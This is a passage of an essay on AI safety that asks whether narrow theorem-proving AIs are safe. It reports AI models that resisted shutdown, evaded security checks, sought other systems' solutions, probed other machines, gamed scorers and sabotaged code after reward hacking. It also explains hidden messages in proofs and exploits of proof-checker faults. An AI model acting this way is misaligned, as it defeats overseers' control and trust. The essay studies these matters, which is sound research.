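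They also consider what happens if developers get the goal wrong. An AI that accidentally pursues puzzle-solving without limit seems less bad to them than one that has learned human values with the sign reversed and so seeks out whatever people most dislike. This comparison is fair, but the puzzle-solver could still try to take over everyone's computers. They also worry about manipulation, because an AI with a good model of people has most of what it needs to manipulate them.

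Hubinger agrees that dangerous thinking could be easier to prevent in an AI that doesn't model people, but argues that an AI that reasoned only about its own problems might still build another that reasoned about the outside world. For example, a theorem prover asked for an efficient search program might write one that learned about its surroundings.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a debate on the subject between Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah worried mainly that people would no longer be able to oversee how the AI thinks. An AI learns about people as it tries to satisfy human overseers, so developers who want to keep it ignorant of people have to give up much of that oversight. The AI might then learn to think in the wrong way without anyone correcting it. Garrabrant took this danger seriously, along with the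 danger of AI that models people, which he thought researchers had neglected. Shah doubted that AI without models of people would get far, but he supported steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

Theorem proving is an unusually good example for Garrabrant's side because a program can check the results. This doesn't fully answer Shah, since the program checks only the finished proof, not the thinking that produced it.

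### How much can a proof carry?

People usually want more from a prover than Alice's single bit. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a forum post, uses the word "slack" for the freedom an AI has to choose among acceptable answers, and slack grows quickly as the output gets richer:

| What people receive | What the AI can choose | What a sound checker rules out |
|---|---|---|
| One bit about a theorem they chose | Whether to hand over a proof it has found | A false "proved" |
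| The formal proof | Which valid proof to give, and how to write it | An invalid proof, but not a message hidden in a valid one |
| A proof written for human readers | Every word | Nothing, unless a formal version comes with it |
| A theorem the AI chose, with a proof | What people learn and build on next | A false theorem, but not a true one chosen for its effects |

Even a one-bit answer gives the AI a little room to send a hidden message, because it can pretend to fail. The post proposes shutting it down if it gives up on more than 1% of questions. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions and the AI could prove every one. It could encode about 800 bits, or roughly 100 characters of text, by choosing which 100 to leave unproved. That isn't much, and somebody would have to decode it. A bigger drawback is that the rule works only if the questions are easy enough for an honest prover to answer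 at least 99% of them, which excludes most problems worth asking a superhuman mathematician.

A formal proof has far more room for a hidden message, because there are usually many valid ways to order the steps, split the argument into smaller results and name things. In a proof of 17 million lines, the length of the one for the Riemann hypothesis, one free choice between two options in every hundred lines could encode about 21,000 characters, or several pages of text. Developers could run the proof through a separate program that removes comments, replaces the names and puts the steps in a standard order. They could also demand the shortest proof, which would leave almost no choice, but a checker can't easily confirm that no shorter proof exists.

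Some valid answers are dangerous in themselves. In the post's example, someone asks the AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it does so. The AI could return a program that sorts perfectly and also starts a nuclear war, because the user didn't ask for a proof that the program does nothing else.

To make this harder, the post suggests scrambling the questions. People would translate each problem into a matching puzzle about two networks of dots and lines, shuffle the dots at random, and unscramble the AI's answer afterwards. An AI that doesn't know which dot stands for what can't easily choose an answer for the effects it would have. The post's matching puzzle is probably too simple to express every such problem, but a related puzzle, finding a small network inside a larger one, would work. Because the shuffle hides only the labels, a clever enough AI might still recognise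 the shape of a huge network that appeared in many questions, such as an encoding of Wikipedia, and work out the rest. The post acknowledges this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Letting the AI write proofs for people to read removes most of the protection. The AI then chooses the explanation, the emphasis and any remarks about what to study next, so it is an ordinary oracle that discusses mathematics. Readers can insist on a formal proof to check that the theorem is true, but this doesn't show whether they should follow the advice that comes with it. Letting the AI choose the theorem is riskier still if the subject is AI design. A true theorem about a new kind of learning algorithm could persuade engineers to build the algorithm, even though the theorem might not cover its most important property.

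### Shallow and deep mathematicians

The danger of a prover may also depend on the kind of thinking needed to prove hard theorems. Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects several of Yudkowsky's remarks. He is among the most pessimistic writers on AI safety, but he was relatively hopeful about mathematics.

Yudkowsky imagined a case in which a machine-readable proof of one theorem, only mildly beyond human reach, would somehow save the world. A plausible way to get the proof would be to build a shallow mind that memorised an enormous number of fairly simple patterns from practice proofs, with an outer program, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero, directing the search. The system would use broad memory and deep search instead of the kind of abstraction people use. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but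 he thought building a superhuman prover that wasn't agentic would plausibly be much easier than making other powerful AI safe.

Yudkowsky warned that an AI that did mathematics more deeply might not stay limited to mathematics. People didn't evolve to prove theorems, but do it with the same general reasoning they used to make stone tools and deal with other people. A machine that learned to prove theorems in a similarly deep way might therefore have much of what it needed for those other tasks. Human mathematicians also pursue goals, proving one result in order to reach another. Yudkowsky compared this to a system that drives red cars and may never have driven a blue one. The skill is nearly the same, so a small change inside the system could make it drive blue cars.

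Ngo thought that a prover could become far better than any human at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the real world. He argued that language models like GPT-3 could already do some reasoning while being much less agentic than people, who had evolved in a world where they had to act constantly to survive. He also suggested that people who don't know how various mental abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, remarking that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

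Human mathematicians are weak evidence for Yudkowsky's warning. Evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so human mathematics reuses abilities that developed for other purposes. A machine trained on proofs from the start has no such history. But the argument about goals doesn't depend on evolution, since any prover that tackles long proofs has to choose intermediate results that help prove the final one. This is planning within mathematics, and directing it at anything else would take further knowledge.

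Science would be riskier than mathematics for three reasons raised in the same debate. A program can check a proof, but people have to judge a scientific answer. A scientific system has to form hypotheses about the real world. And designing an experiment means choosing actions for their effects. An AI that only analysed data others had collected would fall in between. Hubinger's STEM AI covers mathematics, science and engineering, so its safety could vary greatly from one problem to the next.

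The model that proved the Riemann hypothesis is general-purpose, so its success doesn't test the shallow route. But it does suggest why companies may not take that route, since they can get superhuman proofs from models they are building for other purposes.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker tests each step of a proof against a list of axioms and a small set of rules for drawing conclusions. If the checker works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if a hostile AI wrote the proof.

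Most modern checkers give this job to a small central program called a kernel, following a design from an early system called Edinburgh LCF. Only the kernel can accept a statement as a theorem. The rest of the software can search, guess and make mistakes, but the kernel has to check the result. People therefore need to trust only the kernel instead of the whole system. Most AI output is much harder to verify, because checking an answer can take as much skill as producing it.

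A checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can state a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. Contradictory assumptions are worse because any conclusion follows from them. Any claim about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's discussion forum that AI-written proofs can look believable simply because inconsistent assumptions were placed before the theorem, though this had been rare so far.

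Choosing theorems in advance, as Alice insists, helps here because the prover then can't influence what the statements mean. It helps less with a long modern proof that depends on new definitions. If the AI wrote a definition that appears in the theorem, people have to read it as carefully as the theorem itself.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can also contain a mistake. In July 2026 an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed how serious such a mistake could be. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even, and triple it and add one when it's odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

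On July 25 Ramana Kumar, who had co-written *Thoughts on Human Models* seven years earlier, published a formal disproof, made with AI assistance, that turned out to be false. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, the disproof passed both checkers because of two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and the old version of nanoda inspected that part but missed a different error in it. Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean fault on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

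The fault was in the code, not in the mathematical theory behind Lean. It could be triggered only by submitting a proof by an unusual route, so ordinary work by honest mathematicians was very unlikely to trigger it. But the July 28 release notes from Lean (2026) state that the fault could defeat comparator, the tool people use to check proofs from sources they don't trust. Patrick Hulin had found another, less serious fault with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The July 22 notes from Lean (2026) state that comparator blocked that one.

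The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three more faults that made it possible to prove a contradiction, all now fixed. Using OpenAI's internal models, the company's Daniel Selsam had reported all three. Each needed a deliberately constructed proof. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, notes that researchers have found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

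People found and fixed these faults quickly, which is reassuring, and AI should help remove many of those that remain. But the same search that helps a developer repair a checker would also help a prover get an invalid proof accepted, and the prover needs only one fault that the developers have missed.

Using several checkers is a good defence if they are unrelated. If an AI has a one in ten chance of finding a usable fault in each of two unrelated checkers, its chance of fooling both is one in a hundred. If one checker copies the other's design, the chance could stay close to one in ten. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean proofs, shared the Collatz fault because its code for that part was adapted from the official kernel. A completely different proof system gives better protection. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz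 (2026) used Isabelle to verify a result that Alpöge had found with help from Claude and that others had checked in Lean.

A fault in the verifier would do more damage to the provability oracle than to ordinary mathematics. If the prover could make the verifier output 1 for any statement, it could lie as well as withhold proofs, and Bob's objection to the question about two policies would apply again. Some faults could be worse. A Lean file can run other programs while Lean processes it, so an unsafe set-up could let the prover affect the computer itself instead of only outputting one bit.

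Two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof within a year that passes comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Max expects this to happen, and Thomas is betting against it. Kumar's disproof wouldn't have counted, because reviewers, including Claude, could spot the trick.

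Max argues that reinforcement learning repeatedly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving. Thomas also expects models to cheat and expects more faults in Lean. But he thinks a false proof would be brittle. Experts could convert it to another form, trace how Lean processed it, and search for the few commands that such tricks need, and it would probably fail one of these checks. His argument is weaker when the flaw is buried in millions of lines, which worries him too.

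Thomas's defence needs people to examine the proof, whereas Alice's oracle is safe partly because nobody does. A designer could compromise by sealing each accepted proof and letting only other checkers read it, including ones built later. That would catch some false proofs, but perhaps years after people had acted on the bit.

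## What have AIs given narrow or harmless tasks done?

AI systems have done a great deal of harmless work, and people have recorded how some of them behaved. In an old thought experiment, a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the Earth into computers. The closest real case is the proof that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026, and nobody has reported that Claude seized anything to do it.

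### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of a model the company had not released. Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on November 16.

The argument builds on a method that proved a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points, and this repeated vanishing has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a much simpler problem, and he guided the work to the right setting for them. Claude then suggested replacing the repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another.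 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge admits he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose that ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish.

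Anthropic has described Claude's earlier, unsuccessful attempt in more detail. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Anthropic reports that it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". The hard problem led Claude to use much more computing power, but within sessions that a user had opened for that purpose.

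The argument that a theorem prover would seize power applies only to a system that plans, knows enough about the world, will use any means to reach its goal, and has an opportunity worth taking. Claude meets the first two conditions reasonably well. Coordinating 60 subagents takes planning, and a general-purpose model's knowledge includes the facts that computers exist and that people can switch them off.

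It is much less clear that Claude would use any means, since Anthropic also trains it to respect limits and to care about things other than theorems. It probably had no opportunity worth taking, either. Its user worked for a company with enormous computing resources and could presumably have asked for more. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticises Alpöge for not disclosing how much computing power he used. But suppose Claude had a 30% chance of finding a proof on the machines it was given and would have had a 40% chance with stolen machines. If a failed theft would have ended the project, stealing would have improved Claude's odds of a proof only if the theft had a better than 75% chance of success. No one thinks that a 2026 model had anything close to that chance of taking over the world's computers.

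The project therefore can't show whether Claude behaved well because of its values or its circumstances. If Claude behaved well because it already had all the computers it could use, that is little evidence of how it would behave on a problem that needs more computers than its users can supply.

### Was the proof a warning sign?

Yudkowsky thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very bad news. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that forecasters had still expected it to remain unsolved until 2035. He argues that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't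 weapons-grade, but the same production line might soon make uranium that is.

This argument is about ability, so it would hold even if Claude had behaved perfectly throughout. It also undermines the idea that a system is harmless if its subject is harmless. A theorem about prime numbers can't hurt anyone, but developers can use the prover's training methods for other purposes.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the more reassuring possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same model might struggle to plan a wedding. That could well be true, but it is only partly reassuring, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding. Williams acknowledges that the proof might foreshadow even faster progress in AI.

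Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that AI is advancing very quickly but finds its behaviour encouraging. He thinks Claude has become trustworthy enough to work unsupervised for weeks. Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed anything wrong if Claude had said that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond it, or had persuaded Alpöge to choose an easier problem. As far as anyone knows, Claude also didn't break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider concludes that superhuman research ability has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, so people may be able to use AI for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to trust.

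Snider's point about effort is a good one, because Claude worked hard where slacking would have been hard to catch. But a model that had simply learned to chase successful results would also have worked hard. The absence of a break-in is weaker evidence, since Snider expects new security measures would have stopped one. A commenter on his post suspects that today's alignment methods will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong motive to see them fail. If so, people couldn't learn much about later systems from several weeks of good behaviour on one problem.

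### The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture

Snider's imaginary break-in resembles something an OpenAI model had already attempted. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the same model had broken restrictions during limited internal use, which led the company to pause access to it.

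The incidents OpenAI describes happened during work other than the conjecture. It doesn't report that the model broke out of its restrictions while working on the conjecture.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, trying for an hour until it got past restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

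OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the method and credited the OpenAI model. No one was hurt, and the improvement was real, but the model had published OpenAI's work against instructions and changed what other people and AI systems did next.

In another case, someone asked the model to solve a problem that other systems had already solved, and the model tried to get their private solutions. When a security check blocked it, it found a way around the check and openly explained what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say what subject the problem was in. For a system trying to produce the right answer, stealing the answer is much more useful than stealing a computer, because it makes success almost certain. It is also usually far easier.

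OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training a model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer. Forgetting might explain some of the incidents, but not cases where a model describes the security check it is evading.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a resource it had been using was missing. It explored its user's other machines and tried, without success, to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. This case is perhaps the closest in the account to the resource-seeking in the thought experiment,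 though on a far smaller scale.

A more serious incident, also in July 2026, involved a task that was limited but whose subject was not harmless. Thousands of OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, which should have ended the task, and turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them.

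### Will a model stop in the middle of a maths problem?

Incidents like these are hard to interpret because nobody designed them as experiments. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a controlled test using a task about as harmless as any. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues carried out the test on 13 leading models, and Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

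Each model worked through a list of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the resistance rate fell sharply for GPT-5 (to 0%) and o3 (to 2%), but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When they told Grok 4 to accept a shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, it resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that this instruction took priority over every other.

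Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, thought unclear instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown. The models had an explicit task but only a vague idea of how it ranked against the shutdown. When the team told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Models with a strong survival instinct would have resisted more after that explanation.

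Thorstad has other objections to treating the test as evidence of catastrophic risk. The models weren't doing anything harmful when asked to stop, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last objection is fair for the versions of the test that told models to comply, but without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time.

The DeepMind result is evidence against a general desire to survive, but it is compatible with models resisting shutdown in order to finish a task, as Russell's coffee-fetching machine would. The models acted as if finishing some sums mattered more than allowing the shutdown when the instructions were ambiguous, but most of them put the shutdown first when the instructions were clear. Clear instructions can therefore help with conflicts that people anticipate. But a model may need a specific instruction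 for every shortcut that might help with its task, and nobody can write them all.

### Newer shutdown tests

A model may also reasonably doubt that a vague shutdown request is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a way to check. They cut off recordings of AI agents doing software work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or use a tool to verify that the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

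The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations with developers). They tried six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

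These rates are low, but they depended heavily on whether the model could verify the request. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results. Its last column comes from a separate test in which Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised request to stop in a file or other data the model had to read. The right response in that test was to carry on.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
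|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. Fake requests rarely stopped it. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to obey both genuine and fake requests, so anyone who could add a sentence to its files could usually stop its work. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore sensible caution, and a test that rewarded a model for stopping whenever any text told it to would favour the wrong behaviour.

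Caution can't explain all of the noncompliance. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the responses that didn't comply came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, which is roughly 180 of 21,000 responses. Some of the failures there were only confusion, such as when a model agreed to stop but chose the option for a delay. In about a quarter of the failures with a recorded reason, the model put the task first. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request in one test, then asked for a delay because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it. It also treated a token-budget warning with an instruction to stop at once as a reason to hurry and finish.

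If unfinished work creates the pressure, one might expect resistance to increase as a task nears completion. On SWE-bench, the resistance rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, it peaked around the middle and then fell, largely because Qwen had treated early requests as suspicious. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motivation. The benchmark tests didn't execute the models' commands, so they show what a model proposed to do next but not how far it would have gone to keep working.

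Repairing software is about as harmless as solving sums, but the models' behaviour varied widely across software tasks. Qwen failed to comply 13 times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. Knowing that a task is harmless, or even that it involves programming, isn't enough to predict whether a model will stop.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether reinforcement learning encourages instrumental goals. It gave language models written scenarios in which acquiring resources, copying themselves or avoiding oversight would help with an assigned goal. In one case, a model whose task was to make money tried to replicate itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason towards correct results tended to show such behaviour more often than models tuned mainly on human ratings. This fits the theory, but the models also differed in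 ability and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

Better evidence about training comes from experiments in which researchers changed it themselves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a single narrow task. In each example, a user asked for help with code and received an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw.

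On a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including remarks that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers then trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. That copy didn't become broadly hostile. Since the code was identical, the harm must have come from what the examples implied about whoever was writing the answers.

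Researchers also trained a model to continue lists of numbers. Some of the numbers had sinister associations, such as 666, but the lists contained nothing else objectionable. This model gave hostile answers too, although only when the questions had a format similar to the training data. The task looks harmless, and a person checking only the subject matter would probably have approved the whole data set.

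Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, showed that reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

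The researchers prevented most of this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model kept cheating, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour. The result is hopeful because developers may be able to limit the damage from a faulty reward before they find the fault. It also shows that changing the instructions can change what a model learns from the same tasks and rewards.

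The experiment was somewhat artificial. The researchers wanted to study what happens after a model learns to cheat, so they chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and made sure the model knew how. The 12% is therefore not the rate to expect from models in ordinary use.

### The task, the rewards or the imitation of people?

The misbehaviour in these cases could come from at least three sources: the content of the task, training that rewards persistence and high scores, and habits learned from human writing.

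A task's subject explains little by itself about how an AI behaves. In Palisade's test, the mathematics problems stayed the same, but a single instruction made GPT-5 go from resisting shutdown nearly every time to never resisting. Betley and colleagues got opposite results from the same code. The cybersecurity test that ended at Hugging Face is the main case where the subject clearly mattered, because the test required the same skills as a break-in.

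The form of a task may matter more than its subject. The OpenAI model could try to take other systems' solutions because those solutions existed, and the agents in the cybersecurity test had both stored answers to find and a scoring system to manipulate. The Riemann hypothesis was an open problem, so Claude had no complete proof to steal. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on a separate proof, in a 940-page manuscript, but by his own account it was far from ready. Several independently written checkers then examined Claude's result. Short of exploiting a fault in a proof checker, the easiest way to produce an acceptable proof was probably to find a real one. A maths benchmark with its answers stored on the same computer would not have this advantage.

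Rewarding models for persistence and scores would explain the OpenAI incidents well. The company's earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, while the one designed for long tasks kept looking for a way past it. But the new model was also far more capable, and OpenAI reports that the earlier ones had failed to find the weaknesses it found. A less able model might have broken the same rules if it had known how. The Anthropic experiment is stronger evidence for this explanation because it followed one model through training, and the wider misbehaviour appeared as the model learned to cheat for reward.

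But training of this kind doesn't always produce a model that won't stop. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 can both work on their own for long periods, and with a signature check they complied with almost every shutdown request on Terminal-Bench. Developers seem able to teach a model both to persist and to accept interruption, at least in situations like those they trained or tested it on.

Imitation is the best explanation for what Betley and colleagues found, since their training involved no rewards for results. Numbers like 666 are linked to hostility only through human writing, where the sort of character who likes them also wants to dominate the world. A model trained on a great deal of such writing may adopt the character along with the numbers. Imitation could also explain the effect of telling Anthropic's model that cheating was allowed, since someone who cheats with permission isn't usually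 a villain in human writing.

On present evidence, rewards and imitation probably work together. Rewards make a behaviour more common, and what the model has learned from people influences which other behaviours come with it. Bengio gives a similar account of how AI agents get their goals. If so, a prover trained from the start only on formal proofs should be less prone to this spread from one behaviour to others, because it would have no characters to imitate, though it could still learn to exploit its checker.

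### The missing comparisons

Testing that prediction would require a much narrower system. Nearly all of these cases involve general-purpose models that happened to be working on mathematics, code or a test, so they provide little evidence about systems that can do only one thing.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closer. It learned to prove theorems through reinforcement learning in Lean, a formal proof language, and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A general-purpose model translated many problems into Lean for its training, but AlphaProof itself acts only by writing steps in formal proofs. There are no well-known reports of AlphaProof resisting shutdown or breaking into other computers. But it can't read a shutdown request and has no tools for a break-in, so its clean record is evidence that tight limits on what a system can do prevent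 many kinds of trouble, not evidence about the system's goals.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could train AlphaProof and a general-purpose model on the same theorems for the same length of time, using a checker with a known fault. They could then see which learned to exploit the fault, and whether the general-purpose model became more likely to cheat elsewhere. The experiment would be cheap for a large AI company.

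Selective reporting makes the existing cases harder to weigh. Companies decide which incidents to publish, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of sessions its examples came from. If one long session in 10,000 involved a serious breach, a company that ran a million sessions would expect 100 breaches, and one that ran 10,000 would expect one. A blog post with two vivid examples could come from either company. Companies rarely publish posts about sessions where nothing went wrong, unless the sessions produced a notable result such as a famous theorem.

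Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident in detail, but they could have missed a great deal. They focused mostly on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, although OpenAI had seen signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of those agents had taken part in the attack. The researchers don't think this agent deceived them, but they couldn't confirm that.

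The reassuring evidence from the Riemann project has a similar gap. Mathematicians have examined the proof about as thoroughly as anyone could in the time available. Rubinstein independently checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations that its main theorems depend on. But the public record of how Claude behaved while finding the proof consists mainly of a four-page note by a colleague at the company that makes Claude. Logs of the six weeks would show whether Claude ever asked for more computers, ran into a restriction it disliked or looked for somebody else's proof, and what it did next.

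## Would restricted AI be useful enough, and would the restriction last?

Every limit on what an AI can output also removes some of its uses. A result from October 2026 gives an idea of how much people would lose. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm that Claude had discovered. One of the problems it solves is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Decades of work had improved on that only slightly, and many computer scientists had come to assume that nobody could bring the exponent below 2. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps.

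If people had used Claude only as a one-bit prover, whose proofs nobody reads, they would have learned that the assumption was false. That is worth knowing, because earlier researchers had proved that a faster method for 3SUM would lead to faster methods for many other problems. But the method itself would have remained in an unread formal proof, in a form few people could read. Alman and Vassilevska Williams studied the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and explained it so that non-specialists could follow. They could do this only because Claude's output reached people who could read it and build on it.

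The loss is greater outside mathematics. A doctor or an engineer usually wants a plan, and no program can confirm that a plan is good.

### Would one safe AI make the others safer?

If one company accepted these losses and built only a theorem prover, the world might be hardly any safer, because other companies could still build dangerous systems. The benefit would be much larger if the prover also made those companies safer. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 18%. If one developer switches to a harmless prover, that chance falls to about 17%. If the prover also helps the other nine halve their risk, perhaps by finding flaws in their security, it falls to about 9%.

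Yudkowsky calls the most ambitious version of this a pivotal act, an action that decisively improves the world's prospects. In practice it usually means using an early powerful AI to stop anyone from building a catastrophic one. He said he would be "extremely interested" in a pivotal act that needed only proofs, with no explanations for people to read. Such an idea would not put anyone out of danger, and he didn't know how to build the prover safely, but he thought it would immediately become the obvious research to pursue.

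*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, the forum post that collects these remarks, tries to supply such an act:

1. Use the prover to make a very large amount of money, perhaps $100 billion or more.
2. Spend it on an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research.
3. Persuade the people doing that research to stop, and build support for an international ban.

The post's author expects the money to come from fields such as finance, nuclear energy and materials science, and wants people to start looking now for theorems that would be worth money. Few people do this, because it takes deep knowledge of both the mathematics and the field and brings no reward until the prover exists. The author puts the CIA's budget at $15 billion a year, so $100 billion would run an agency of that size for nearly seven years.

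A reader objected that the proposal was two plans, one for getting rich and one for spending the money, and that persuading a billionaire or a government to pay would be easier. The author agreed and added that this could begin without a prover. Another reader warned that an oracle worth $100 billion would attract thieves. The author proposed keeping it in a sealed room with no internet connection, but conceded that a state might still get in.

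The plan assumes that only one careful group has a superhuman prover, and that assumption has aged badly. By late 2026 at least two companies had general-purpose models that produced major new theorems, so neither could expect to keep all the profit from a useful theorem. The third step is the weakest, because paying investigators doesn't give them authority over a government that wants to continue. The author spent much less time on this step and more or less admits its weakness.

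Requiring a pivotal act is a demanding test, though. A prover that cut the yearly risk in the example from 18% to 9% would fail it but still be among the most valuable machines ever built.

### Has AI mathematics been of any practical use?

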